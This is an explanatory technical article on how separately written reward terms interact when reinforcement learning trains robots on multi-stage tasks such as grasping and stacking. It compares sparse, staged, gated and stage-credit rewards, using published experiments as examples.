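# How Reward Terms Interact in Multi-Stage Robot Tasks

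## Multi-stage robot tasks and the rewards used to train them

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a task through trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the scores. Robotics researchers use it for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as picking up an object whose position changes from one attempt to the next. Many of these tasks have stages, which are sub-tasks the robot must complete to finish the whole task. To put a cup on a shelf, for example, an arm has to reach the cup, grasp it and then place it.

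The score for a multi-stage task usually comes from several formulas. One may add points for being close to the cup, another may add points for holding it, and a third may subtract points for jerky motion. A composite reward is the single number that a program computes from these separately written terms at each time step. Even if each term looks sensible alone, the robot may get the highest total by never finishing the task, or by finishing one stage in a way that ruins the next. Much of the difficulty in designing a composite reward therefore comes from how its terms interact.

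### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, perhaps twenty per second for a robot arm. At each step the learner, called the agent, receives a description of the situation, called the state. For an arm, the state might include the angle and speed of every joint and the position of the object. The agent then chooses an action, such as a target speed for each joint. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current robot learning the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters. After each action a reward function computes the reward, a single number that depends on the state and the action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until success, failure or a time limit ends it.

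The agent's aim is a high total over the episode, so a good policy may accept a poor reward now for better ones later. The total is the return, and it usually scales down later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, while one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84, so discounting favours speed. It also limits how far ahead the agent looks, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, Murphy equates a discount factor of 1 − 1/T with an agent that expects to continue for about T steps, so at ten steps per second γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. The choice of γ matters more in multi-stage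 tasks because they take longer. A reward 150 steps away keeps 22% of its value at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.05% at γ = 0.95.

The return depends on what happens after the present step, which the agent cannot know in advance. Many algorithms therefore learn a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. Murphy illustrates this with a row of three squares and a single reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the square next to the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Only the last move earns a reward, but the values rise toward the exit, so the agent can find its way by moving to squares with higher values. Information about a reward spreads backwards in this way to the states that lead to it, but only after the agent has come across the reward at least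 once.

### Why a reward for the finished task is hard to find

The task reward is the part of a composite reward that measures only whether the robot completed the whole task. In its simplest form, it is 1 when the object is in place and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero for almost all states and actions. A dense reward changes with nearly every movement. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) gives both versions for several simulated robots. For an arm that pushes a block, the sparse reward is 1 if the block ends up within 0.05 units of the target. The dense reward is −d + d₀, where d is the distance from the block to the target and d₀ is an offset, so any push that moves the block closer to the target raises the reward.

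A good argument for the sparse version is that it rewards only the outcome the designer wants and leaves the method open, so the agent has no intermediate reward to collect instead of achieving that outcome. Long-standing advice in the field is to keep hints about method out of the reward for this reason.

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and it must complete every stage in order before it receives any reward. Suppose, for illustration, that random motion brings the open fingers around the object in one episode out of 100, that the fingers then close and lift it in one out of 100 of those episodes, and that the arm sets it down in the right place in one out of 100 of those. The full sequence then occurs once in a million episodes. At 150 steps per episode, one success takes 150 million steps, and one success is rarely enough to learn from. Until the first success, every reward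 is zero, the value estimates settle near zero everywhere, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another.

One remedy is better exploration. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents Go-Explore, a method that returns to states it has already reached and explores from there. In one test, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified shelf. There were four shelves, two of them behind doors, and the arm received a reward only when the object was on the correct one. It learned to do this in 99% of trials for each shelf. A multi-stage task can therefore be learned from a sparse reward, though ordinary random exploration will seldom succeed. According to the paper, roboticists often use a cruder method, restricting the arm's movement to positions from which a grasp is likely.

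The more common remedy is to add terms to the reward. A stage term rewards progress in one stage or completion of it. A shaping term is any term that a designer adds to guide learning but that does not itself measure the desired outcome. These categories overlap. A term that rewards grasping is a stage term, but it is also a shaping term because the grasp is only a means to the desired outcome. Penalty terms discourage effort, collisions and other unwanted behavior by subtracting from the reward, but they do not help the robot find the goal.

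Stage terms split one long search into several short ones. An agent that earns something for nearing the object soon learns to reach it. Its random finger movements then happen near the object, where they produce a grasp far more often, and once it can grasp, its random arm movements carry the object around. With the invented odds above, three searches of about 100 episodes replace one search of a million, in the ideal case where the agent masters each stage as soon as it finds it. However, the agent now maximises a different sum. A shaping term can change which behaviour earns the most, unless it takes a special form built from a potential, which is a score given to each state.

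### Stage terms in current work

Stage terms remain in use. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes a task in which robots grasp an object by its handles, lift it and transport it, with a separate list of rewards for each stage. The first stage rewards bringing the gripper over the handle, and this reward decays exponentially with horizontal distance. The next stage rewards lowering the gripper onto the handle and adds a bonus for a completed grasp, and a later one rewards the height of the object. Another term is proportional to the number of the stage the robot has reached. The paper attributes some useful habits, such as moving toward the target while still lifting, to the robots' exposure to later rewards.

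*Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (He, Romero-Cano and colleagues, 2026) compares a staged reward with a sparse one, using a recent learning algorithm and a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda arm. The staged reward for pick-and-place is a weighted sum of three terms: the negative distance between gripper and object, a reward for a stable grip, and a reward for progress toward the goal. The arm reached a success rate of about 0.9 after 0.18 to 0.22 million steps with the staged reward and 0.70 to 0.75 million with the sparse one. Both versions ended near 1.0. With an obstacle in the workspace, the arm reached a success rate of 0.7 after 0.55 to 0.60 million steps with the staged reward and about 1.0 million with the sparse one, and both levelled off at 0.80 to 0.83.

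The sparse-reward runs also had help, from hindsight experience replay, which goes back over an episode and replaces the intended goal with the one the robot actually reached, so that a failed attempt counts as a success at something else. He and colleagues were in effect comparing two ways around the search problem, with three random seeds per setting and step counts read off learning curves. On that evidence, the staged reward made learning about three and a half times faster in the easier setting but did not change the final success rate. The speedup matters when experience is hard to collect, but a designer has to weigh it against whatever can go wrong with the extra terms.

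### The Lego experiment of 2017

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick from a table and stack it on another. As far as they knew, nobody had demonstrated learning on a manipulation problem this complex with several freely moving objects. Learning algorithms have advanced since then, but the experiment is still a good place to start because the researchers tried four different rewards on the same arm and task, and recorded what went wrong.

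Popov and colleagues' simulation closely matched a real Jaco arm in their laboratory, with six arm joints and three fingers. At each step the policy received the angles and speeds of all nine joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the pinch site, roughly the point where the fingertips would meet if the gripper closed. It then output nine joint velocities. Each step lasted 50 milliseconds and each episode 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. For every condition they trained 10 agents with different random initial network parameters, and tested each agent for 10 episodes after every 30 episodes of training.

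They first tried the two halves of the task separately, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. When the brick started in the gripper, the first successful stacking policies appeared after about 200,000 steps, or 1,300 episodes. Lifting a brick off the table took about 300,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes. Both figures are from the best setting, in which the algorithm updated its networks 40 times per step of experience. With one update per step, as in the original algorithm, the agents made no visible progress on stacking in a million steps. Still, random exploration could find the reward for either half when the two were trained separately.

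The researchers compared the sparse reward with three composite rewards on the whole task. The reward at each step depends on the furthest stage the arm has completed at that step, and rewards for earlier stages are not added to it.

| Situation at the time step | Sparse reward | Grasp shaping | Reach and grasp shaping | Full composite shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks stacked | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
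| First brick at least 3 cm above the table, not stacked | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5, more as the brick nears its place on the second brick |
| Pinch site in a box around the first brick, brick not lifted | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.125, more as the pinch site nears the first brick |

The sliding amounts in the last column come from two smooth distance terms of the form 1 − tanh²(w·d), where d is the remaining distance and w is a constant. Each term equals 1 when the distance is zero and falls gradually toward 0 as the distance grows. The full composite reward multiplies the first term by 0.125 while the hand approaches the first brick. While the arm carries that brick toward the second one, the reward multiplies the second term by 0.25 and adds the 0.25 for the grasp.

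Agents trained with the sparse reward learned nothing, and those trained with grasp shaping learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they did not go on to stack. Only agents trained with the full composite reward learned the whole task. Popov and colleagues took a mean return above 100 as the sign of a policy that stacks robustly. The table supports this threshold: under the full composite reward, a step without a stack earns at most 0.5, so the undiscounted return of an episode without a stack cannot exceed 75.

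The fourth reward added both distance terms to the third at once, so comparing the two rewards does not show which term made the difference. The agents could already grasp the brick without either term, which suggests it was the one that rewarded carrying the brick toward its destination. Together, the researchers' methods produced robust policies for the full task in less than 10 million steps, which they estimated to be under 10 hours of practice on 16 robots.

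The researchers also varied where episodes began. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, all three composite rewards gave better results, and some agents trained with grasp shaping alone could now do the whole task. With the sparse reward, agents still learned nothing. But when episodes began at random points along successful runs of an already trained controller, every agent trained with the sparse reward learned a robust policy within a million steps, without any stage terms. This method requires successful runs from either a controller that can already solve the task or a human demonstrator.

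Popov and colleagues tested the learned policies from 1,000 random starting positions. The policies lifted the brick in 99.2% of trials, stacked a brick that began in the hand in 98.2%, and completed the full task in 95.5%. These rates measure task completion separately from the reward used in training. The researchers give one rate per task and do not tie it to a particular version of the reward, so the 95.5% shows that the arm could learn the full task reliably, but it can't be attributed to the full composite reward. All of this took place in simulation, where the exact positions of the bricks are already known. Measuring them on a real robot may require extra equipment.

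Popov and colleagues wrote that a suitable reward for a task with several parts is often far from obvious, and that a small mistake in it can make learning fail completely. They met three unexpected failures while designing the terms. In one, a problem of dependence between stages, the reach and grasp terms led the arm to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, a problem of reward size, the agent would not stack because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so it got more reward for holding the brick. In the last, a problem of measurement, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it because the grasping reward took the brick's height from the wrong point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) say in *Specification gaming* that this point was the brick's bottom face.

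## How the way one stage is done limits the next

Every stage except the last leaves the robot and the objects in a handover state, the arrangement from which the next stage has to start. This state covers everything the next stage depends on, such as how the object sits between the fingers, how the arm is bent, and whether the other objects are still within reach. The unsuitable grasp in the Lego experiment earned the grasping reward but was a bad handover state because it did not allow stacking.

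### Listing the handover states

*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) describes each stage by a policy and two sets of states. The stage can begin from any state in the start set, and it counts as done in any state in the success set. Two stages fit together if every success state the earlier policy actually reaches is in the later stage's start set. Researchers often call a policy for one stage a skill, and *LodeStar* (2025) calls it a "hand-off" failure when a skill ends in a state the next skill cannot handle.

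A designer can draw up the list by working backwards from the last stage. The states from which the robot can place the object are the only acceptable results of the grasp, and they limit the hand positions from which the grasp should begin. Fitting each stage only to the next one is not always enough, because small deviations can build up along a sequence. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) therefore uses a learned value function to steer each stage towards end states from which the robot is likely to complete all the remaining stages.

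The table below gives such a list for the Lego task. The middle column shows the conditions that Popov and colleagues rewarded. The conditions in the last column are illustrative, because the paper's reward terms for reaching and grasping include none of that kind.

| Stage | Condition for the stage's reward | What the next stage also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pinch site in a box around the first brick | Fingers open, on either side of two opposite faces |
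| Grasp | Brick at least 3 cm above the table | Brick level and right side up, underside clear of the fingers, grip firm enough to press down |
| Stack | Bricks stacked | Nothing, unless the arm must also let go without pulling the brick off |

The grasping term depends only on the brick's height, so every grasp that lifts it 3 cm earns 0.25 per step, whether or not it leaves the underside clear. Likewise, any stage term that gives its full amount for every success in its own stage does not reflect how that success affects the next stage.

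Research on grasp planning, where a program chooses a grasp before the arm moves, suggests that unsuitable grasps are common. *Pick2Place* (He, Chavan-Dafle and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a robot has to place an object among clutter, most possible grasps may not suit the placement. The right grasp also depends on the destination, so a robot can't choose one only by how secure it is. *A Simple Approach for General Task-Oriented Picking using Placing constraints* (2023) gives the example of a mug that the robot must hold differently for different target places. In *Pick and Place Planning is Better than Pick Planning then Place Planning* (2024), a planner that chose the grasp and the placement together placed objects in clutter more successfully than one that chose the grasp first.

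### Why the learner may settle on the wrong grasp

Unlike a planner, which can compare whole plans before moving, a reinforcement learner has to discover from its own attempts how the grasp affects placement. Popov and colleagues show the unsuitable grasp in a video but do not analyse it in the text, so the following example is a reconstruction that uses their reach and grasp reward with invented success rates.

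Suppose the hand closes on the brick with 110 of the 150 steps left. If the lift fails, the hand stays beside the brick and earns 0.125 × 110 = 13.75 over the rest of the episode. A grasp that lifts the brick earns 0.25 × 110 = 27.5. If the arm also stacks the brick 40 steps later, it earns 0.25 × 40 + 1.0 × 70 = 80. Because stacking earns so much more than holding, an agent that can stack should always choose a grasp that allows it.

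Early in training, the agent can stack only by luck. Suppose a slanted grasp lifts the brick in 90% of attempts but never allows stacking, while a level grasp lifts it in 60% of attempts and leads to stacking after 1% of those lifts. The slanted grasp earns an average reward of 26.1 and the level grasp 22.3, so the slanted grasp is the better choice given the agent's present abilities. The level grasp becomes the better choice only once the agent stacks the brick after about 13% of level lifts.

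Discounting raises that threshold, because the stacking reward arrives 40 steps after the choice of grasp while the holding reward starts at once. With a discount factor of 0.98, the level grasp would earn more only if the arm stacked after more than about 22% of level lifts. With 0.95, the threshold would be about 66%.

The problem becomes harder to undo as the agent shifts to the slanted grasp, because it practices stacking only in episodes with a level grasp, and those become rarer. Its stacking rate stays near 1%, so the level grasp continues to look worse. Exploration still produces occasional level grasps, but these are of little use without the stacking movements that should follow.

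A larger reward for stacking would only partly help. In this example, without discounting, it would have to be about 10 per step instead of 1 for the level grasp to yield more reward from the start. Even then, the agent would have to learn from an event that happens in fewer than one in a hundred of its level grasps.

A reward term for one stage can also hinder the next stage when the earlier one goes well. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes and revises reward code. In one task, a simulated humanoid must catch a basketball and throw it into the goal. The researchers consistently observed that the rewards for catching suppressed exploration of throwing. A likely reason is that a throw begins with letting go of the ball, so the first clumsy throws may lose the catching reward and earn nothing.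 The researchers mention the problem as a limitation but do not measure its size. They suggest giving the policy an explicit input for the current stage, which would let it act differently before and after the catch. That seems sensible, but if the reward for keeping the ball stays in place, the policy will still lose that reward when it lets go.

### Writing the next stage's needs into the reward

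The most direct remedy is to make the earlier term depend on the conditions in the last column of the table. Nouri and colleagues did something like this for a simulated Panda arm that had to grasp a cube and lift it. They scored each pose of the gripper before the grasp as

σ = p(d) × (0.3cₐ + 0.7c_f)

where d is the distance from the gripper to the cube, and p(d) falls from 1 at zero distance to 0 at 8 cm. The term cₐ measures how directly the gripper points at the cube, and c_f measures how squarely the fingers would close on its faces. The grasping term rewards increases in σ, so the arm earns more for lining up its fingers than for merely arriving. The grasp then counts as successful only if both finger pads touch the cube and the cube has risen by more than 5 mm, which the program checks at least three steps after the fingers close. A grasp that slips at once earns no success bonus.

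A designer can also put the condition into the later stage's reward term. In one task from the Reward Design Agent work, a humanoid had to push a box to a target with both hands. It leaned on the box with its torso instead, and the box still moved toward the target. The revised reward multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact score of the hand with the weaker contact, so pushing with the torso earned much less.

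Both versions require the designer to know what the next stage needs, which is easy for a cube but harder for a mug whose destination changes. Each extra condition also makes the robot less likely to earn the reward by chance, and a strict condition may exclude grasps that would have worked.

### Starting episodes in later stages

Another remedy is to let the agent practice the later stage before it settles on a way of doing the earlier one. If some episodes begin with the brick already in the gripper, the arm can learn to stack without first finding a good grasp. In the invented example, its stacking rate after a level grasp could then rise above 13% while it was still trying out different grasps. Such starts helped in the Lego experiment, but the designer has to choose starting grasps that resemble those the arm will later make itself.

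Starting episodes at points along successful runs avoids that choice. Popov and colleagues did this in the version that let agents learn from the end reward alone within a million steps. For each episode, they drew a random number between one and the number of steps the task normally takes. An already trained controller acted for that many steps, and then the learner took over from wherever the arm was. Training episodes lasted only 50 steps, though test episodes still lasted 150.

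Some of these episodes began just before the bricks came together, where random movements could find the reward. The value estimates could then spread back to earlier and earlier starts. The method also deals with the unsuitable grasp, since the grasps in these start states came from a controller that could stack. The controller drives the arm to each start state, so the method needs no simulator that can jump to arbitrary states and could work on a real robot. But designers often lack the controller or demonstrator it depends on.

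### Training a separate policy for each stage

A designer can also train a separate policy for each stage, each with its own reward, and run them in order. No single return then combines the stage rewards, so a reward for catching could not discourage throwing. The handover problem remains, however, because each policy may only work from states like those in its training.

Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWeave*, measured how much this lowers the success rate on a real arm with a multi-fingered hand. Their policies learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards, but they had to hand over to one another in the same way. For each of three tasks, such as unscrewing a nut and putting it into a container, the researchers multiplied the success rates of the separate stages to get an expected rate for the whole task. The expected rate averaged 30%, and the actual rate was 5%. Their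 composition efficiency, the actual rate divided by the expected one, averaged 14% across the tasks.

They then had the robot sample several possible continuations from its current policy near the end of each stage and choose the one that would leave it closest to the starting states in the next stage's demonstrations. The actual success rate rose to 27% and the efficiency to 87%. Each task had only 20 trials, but all three tasks improved. Most of the remaining failures came from the stages themselves. The distance measure covers only the robot's posture, so the robot could still count as ready when its hand is in the right position but the object is badly seated in it.

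A common way to train a series of policies with rewards, called policy sequencing, is to start each policy from the states in which the previous one ends. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* why this breaks down in longer tasks. A policy that must handle more varied starting states tends to end in more varied states, so the range widens for each later policy in the chain. In furniture assembly, for example, an arm may knock the other parts out of place while attaching one.

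Their method, T-STAR, keeps the end states close to what the next policy can handle. It trains a small network to output a value near 1 for states from which the next policy has succeeded and near 0 for states in which the current policy ends. When a policy completes its stage, it receives this output as an extra reward, on top of a reward for the stage itself and one for resembling demonstrations. The extra term automatically makes the reward for finishing a stage depend on how useful the result is to the next one, which a designer would otherwise have to arrange by hand.

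Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR in simulation on a table and a chair, each with four parts to attach:

| Method | Table: share of parts attached | Table: fully assembled | Chair: share of parts attached | Chair: fully assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 0.63 | 59% | 0.77 | 0% |
| T-STAR | 0.90 | 87% | 0.89 | 56% |

The chair results show how misleading partial progress can be. With policy sequencing, the arm learned to attach the first three parts, which looks like 77% of the task, but never attached the last one. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the wide and shifted range of states in which the third policy ended. Their plots show these end states spreading out during training under policy sequencing but not under T-STAR.

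T-STAR used a lot of training data, with 200 demonstrations for each part and 200 million steps of simulated experience for each piece of furniture. The arm also returned to a standard pose after every part, so only the state of the furniture could cause problems in the next stage. T-STAR still clearly outperformed policy sequencing, which had the same demonstrations, steps and resets.

### A chain of policies compared with a single policy

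Nouri and colleagues used the simpler approach, without demonstrations, on a shorter task. They trained one policy to reach the cube, one to grasp it and one to lift it by 10 cm. They stopped training each policy once it had succeeded in at least 95% of test episodes in three consecutive evaluations. They then ran the finished policy for 500 episodes and saved the complete state of the simulator at each success. The next policy started each training episode from a randomly chosen saved state, so it practised from the states in which it would actually take over.

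For comparison, they trained a single policy on the whole task. They ran each method 15 times with different random seeds and tested each result on the same 30 cube positions.

| | Chain of three policies | Single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average training steps | About 195,000 in total | About 292,000, leaving out one run that never reached the target |
| Mean success rate | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 0.103 | 0.253 |
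| Success rate of the worst seed | 0.667 | 0.000 |

The single policy had the higher average even though one of its 15 runs failed completely. Without that run, its average would be about 0.98. The failed run used its full budget of a million steps, and including it would raise the single policy's average to about 339,000 training steps. The single policy usually ended up better, but the chain needed fewer steps and never failed completely. A designer who can do several runs and keep the best might reasonably prefer the single policy.

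The comparison does not show that chaining itself caused these differences. The single policy's reward contained a distance penalty, a reward for new lifting progress and a bonus for success, but no term for lining up the fingers, which the chain's reward covered in detail. The chain also used a scripted routine to close the fingers and begin the lift once the gripper was in position. Nouri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the rewards, and propose giving the single policy extra rewards for grasping in future work.

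The results say more about the handovers. The success rate of the chain is the product of three conditional rates, each counted only over the episodes that reached that stage:

0.956 (reach) × 0.912 (grasp) × 0.985 (lift) ≈ 0.858

Tested alone, the three policies had succeeded at rates of 0.978, 0.940 and 0.987, whose product is 0.907. By the measure used in SkillWeave, the composition efficiency is about 95%. The other 5% may not come from the handovers, because reaching has no predecessor and its rate was still 0.022 lower in the chain than alone. The drop for grasping was only slightly larger, at 0.028. Grasping accounted for 38 of the 64 failures, but it also had the lowest success rate when tested alone. Training on the predecessor's end states therefore seems to have worked well on this task, which had one object and three short stages.

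Nouri and colleagues then extended the chain to stacking. They kept the three policies unchanged and trained a fourth to place the cube on another one, starting from successful lifts. The longer chain succeeded in 0.716 of episodes. The first three policies delivered a lifted cube in 385 of 450 episodes, and the fourth stacked it in 322 of those. Placing accounted for 63 of the 128 failures, and 46 of those 63 ran out of time. The placing policy could move the gripper but not rotate it, so it could not correct a cube that arrived at an angle. The researchers do not say how often that happened. Keeping the earlier policies fixed saves training, but the grasp can't adapt to a stage that nobody had planned for when it was trained.

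The researchers tried the same idea on navigation, in a grid of four rooms. One policy learned to move to a given square and another to pass through a doorway. Together they reached the goal in 55.5% of episodes on new layouts after about 100,000 training steps, while a single policy reached it in 2.0% after 500,000. The handover states were easy to specify because each doorway has one square on either side. The researchers also gave the two policies a handwritten plan for each layout, which the single policy did not have.

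### Learning the stages in parallel

Training the stages one after another fixes how the robot grasps before it has tried to place anything. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023) instead trained all stages at the same time, on real robots stacking irregular blocks. The sub-tasks included reaching and grasping, lifting, placing, stacking, and finally leaving the block stacked with the gripper at least 10 cm away. Each had its own reward and policy, though the policies shared most of one neural network.

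During an episode, a scheduler chose which policy to run and when to switch, to earn the reward for the final sub-task. All the policies then learned from the same recorded movements, with each policy's own reward used to score them. This helps with handovers because the scheduler combines the sub-tasks in different orders, so the later policies practise from many different grasps. The final sub-task's policy also has only the final result in its return, so training doesn't favour a grasp that lifts well but stacks badly. That policy can still learn from the grasping policy's experience.

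After the first 330,000 or so episodes, the robots succeeded in 26% of attempts. The researchers then trained new policies on the recorded data alone, and the best of them succeeded in 92%. Another 70,000 episodes and a further round of training raised the rate to 96%, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The researchers attribute the jump from 26% to 92% to larger networks and to training on all the data from the start, so the figures do not isolate the effect of learning the stages in parallel. At up to 20 seconds each, the roughly 400,000 episodes took up to about 2,200 hours of robot time, or nine days of continuous running for the ten robots, not counting the time to reset the blocks.

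### Rewarding only the final stable state

The remaining option is to drop the stage terms and reward only the final state, defined strictly enough to exclude bad handovers. *Contact Is Not Capture* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated arm that catches objects floating inside a spacecraft. The arm has to touch the object to catch it, but without gravity or a table to hold the object still, a finger that touches it too early can easily push it out of reach for good.

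The learned policies in their tests touched 95.3% to 97.7% of the objects but held only 80.1% to 87.8% at the end. A reward for contact would have been near its maximum for all of these policies, and would have been the same for a push as for the start of a grasp. The researchers instead gave a reward of 1 at the end of the 12-second episode if the arm had held the object securely throughout the last second, and 0 otherwise. A hold counted as secure if both fingers pressed on the object with at least 0.5 newtons and the object hardly moved relative to the gripper. The arm could open its fingers and try again while the object was within reach.

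With this reward, 120,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 83.5% to 87.8% and reduced the number of objects lost in 1,800 trials from 207 to 138. This sparse reward was usable only because the policy had already learned to do the task most of the time from 16,000 successful demonstrations. Wang and colleagues generated the demonstrations automatically, using a planner that had access to the exact position and motion of every object in the simulator. They did not train a policy with a contact reward for comparison, so it is unknown how much such a term would have hurt.

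## Ways of combining stage terms into one reward

A designer who keeps the stage terms must combine several scores into one number at every time step. The choice of formula matters most when the robot has made progress on a late stage without completing an earlier one. Suppose an arm has to grasp a block and carry it to a goal, and three stage terms each give a score between 0 and 1. The reach score rises as the hand nears the block, the grasp score is 1 while the hand holds the block and 0 otherwise, and the place score rises as the block nears the goal. The arm reaches for the block but knocks it most of the way to the goal. The reach score is then 0.9, the grasp score 0 and the place score 0.8.

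The table gives the reward for this state under four common forms, one of them in two versions. For comparison, it also gives the rewards for the state just before the knock and for an arm that is carrying the block properly but is still some distance from the target. All weights are 1, and the numbers in brackets are the reach, grasp and place scores.

| Form | Formula | Before the knock (0.9, 0, 0.2) | After the knock (0.9, 0, 0.8) | Carrying the block (1, 1, 0.4) |
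|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | reach + grasp + place | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gated sum | reach + grasp + (place, only while grasped) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest active stage, place term without a grasp check | (2 + place) / 3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Highest active stage, place term with a grasp check | reach / 3 before a grasp, (2 + place) / 3 during one | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Product | reach × grasp × place | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

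The two sums have a maximum of 3 and the other forms a maximum of 1, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. The knock adds 0.6 to the plain sum and nothing to the gated sum or the product. The reward is higher for the knocked block than for the carried one only in the third row.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results. Using one assumes that the robot can usefully make progress on any term at any time, and that a given gain on one term always makes up for a given loss on another. These assumptions are reasonable for an arm that has to approach an object and turn its palm towards it, since it can do both at once. They are less reasonable for grasping and placing, because if the goal is on a shelf, no amount of progress towards it makes up for a missing grasp.

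The typical fault is that the robot earns a later term in a way the designer did not intend, as with the knock. Changing the weights does not remove the fault. Halving the weight of the place term halves both the gain from the knock and the reward for carrying the block properly. Whether the knock is a fault depends on the task. If the block only has to slide to a mark on the table, a push is a good solution, and the plain sum rightly rewards it.

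### Gated sums

A gate makes a term count only while a condition holds. *CoorDex* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses gates to train a simulated humanoid robot to take a bottle from a side table while walking past. Its reward is a weighted sum with the gates inside the terms. The bottle counts as grasped if the fingertips are on average less than 10 cm from it and at least two of them, including the thumb, press on something with more than 1 newton. The lifting term counts only during a grasp. The term for the bottle's forward speed also requires the robot to have raised the bottle by more than 1 cm, so the robot gets no reward from this term for knocking the bottle along the table.

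In another of their tasks, the robot opens a fridge door while stepping backwards. The reward for stepping backwards counts only while a fingertip touches the handle. Without that condition, the robot could earn this reward by walking away from the fridge.

A gated sum works only if the program can detect when the condition holds and the robot meets the condition often enough to discover the gated reward. A gated term gives no guidance on how to meet its own condition, so other terms have to provide it. In the bottle task, six terms reward the hand for approaching the bottle and forming a grip, for instance by bringing the thumb opposite the other fingers.

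The robot succeeded in 55% of test episodes with the bottle and dropped it in 40%. Light contact from the thumb and one other finger is enough to open the gate, so at any single step a marginal grip can earn as much from the gated terms as a secure one. A separate term does reward a grasp that lasts. The paper's comparisons vary how the policy controls the body and hand but not the reward, so they don't show how much the gates contributed.

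Gates on grasping also suit these tasks because the robot never has to let go of the object. If the arm in the example sets the block down at the goal and releases it, the gate removes the place term. The arm then receives less reward per step than it would for holding the block at the goal, which is one cause of hovering.

### Crediting the highest active stage

Another form treats one stage at a time as active and gives full credit for all the stages before it. With n stages, of which stage k is active, the reward is

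(k − 1 + score of stage k) / n

*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin et al., 2021) used this form to train a simulated arm to stack a red object on a blue one. The objects came in many shapes, some with slanted sides that made them hard to grip or balance. The reward has five stages, and the active one is the highest whose score exceeds 0.1.

| Stage | Score | Reward while active |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | Closeness of the gripper to the red object, times a factor that rises from 0.5 to 1 as the gripper closes on it | 0 to 0.2 |
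| Lift | Grip, times a height factor that rises from 0 at 5.5 cm to 1 at 10 cm | 0.22 to 0.4 |
| Hover | Closeness of the red object to a point 4 cm above the blue one | 0.42 to 0.6 |
| Stack | 1 if the red object is within 3 cm horizontally and 1 cm vertically of that point | 0.8 |
| Leave | Stack score, times the closeness of the gripper to a height 10 cm above the red object | 0.82 to 1.0 |

"Hover" here means a stage in which the arm holds one object above another, not staying in a rewarded state to avoid finishing.

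Giving full credit for earlier stages means the robot can let go without losing reward. When the gripper opens and moves away, the grip score falls, but the reward rises from 0.8 towards 1.0 because the stack and leave scores don't depend on the grip. In a plain sum with a grasp term, the robot would lose that term's reward by letting go.

The form works as intended only if a stage's score can't pass the threshold until the robot has completed the earlier stages. The hover score does not guarantee this, because it depends only on where the two objects are. By the paper's distance formula, the score passes 0.1 once the red object is within about 17 cm of the target point. So if the objects are the same height, a red object on the floor within about 16 cm of the blue one counts as hovering.

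Suppose the two are side by side with their centres 5 cm apart. The hover score is then about 0.64, and the reward is (2 + 0.64) / 5, or 0.53. An arm that has gripped the red object and lifted it to full height more than 17 cm from the target point gets only 0.40. The rule also removes the guidance the arm needs most, because the reach, grasp and lift scores don't affect the reward while the hover stage is active. The arm gets the same reward whether its gripper is beside the red object or at the other end of the workspace.

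The trained policies learned to stack despite this loophole, perhaps because side-by-side objects still earn far less than stacked ones. They also worked on real robots after further training from camera images. A designer can close the loophole by multiplying the hover score by the grip score, as the lift term already does. The stack and leave terms must not include the grip score, because the arm has to let go to finish.

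*Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies* (Rao, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2021) used a closely related reward on the same stacking task. The current stage is the latest one with a score above zero, and every earlier stage is given a score of 1. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the number of stages. The reach and lift stages require a grasp, but the hover and stack stages do not.

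Because the threshold is zero, the exact shape of each score matters. A smooth distance score like the one in Lee and colleagues' reward never reaches zero, so under this rule the hover stage would be active from the first step. The score needs a cut-off distance beyond which it is exactly zero.

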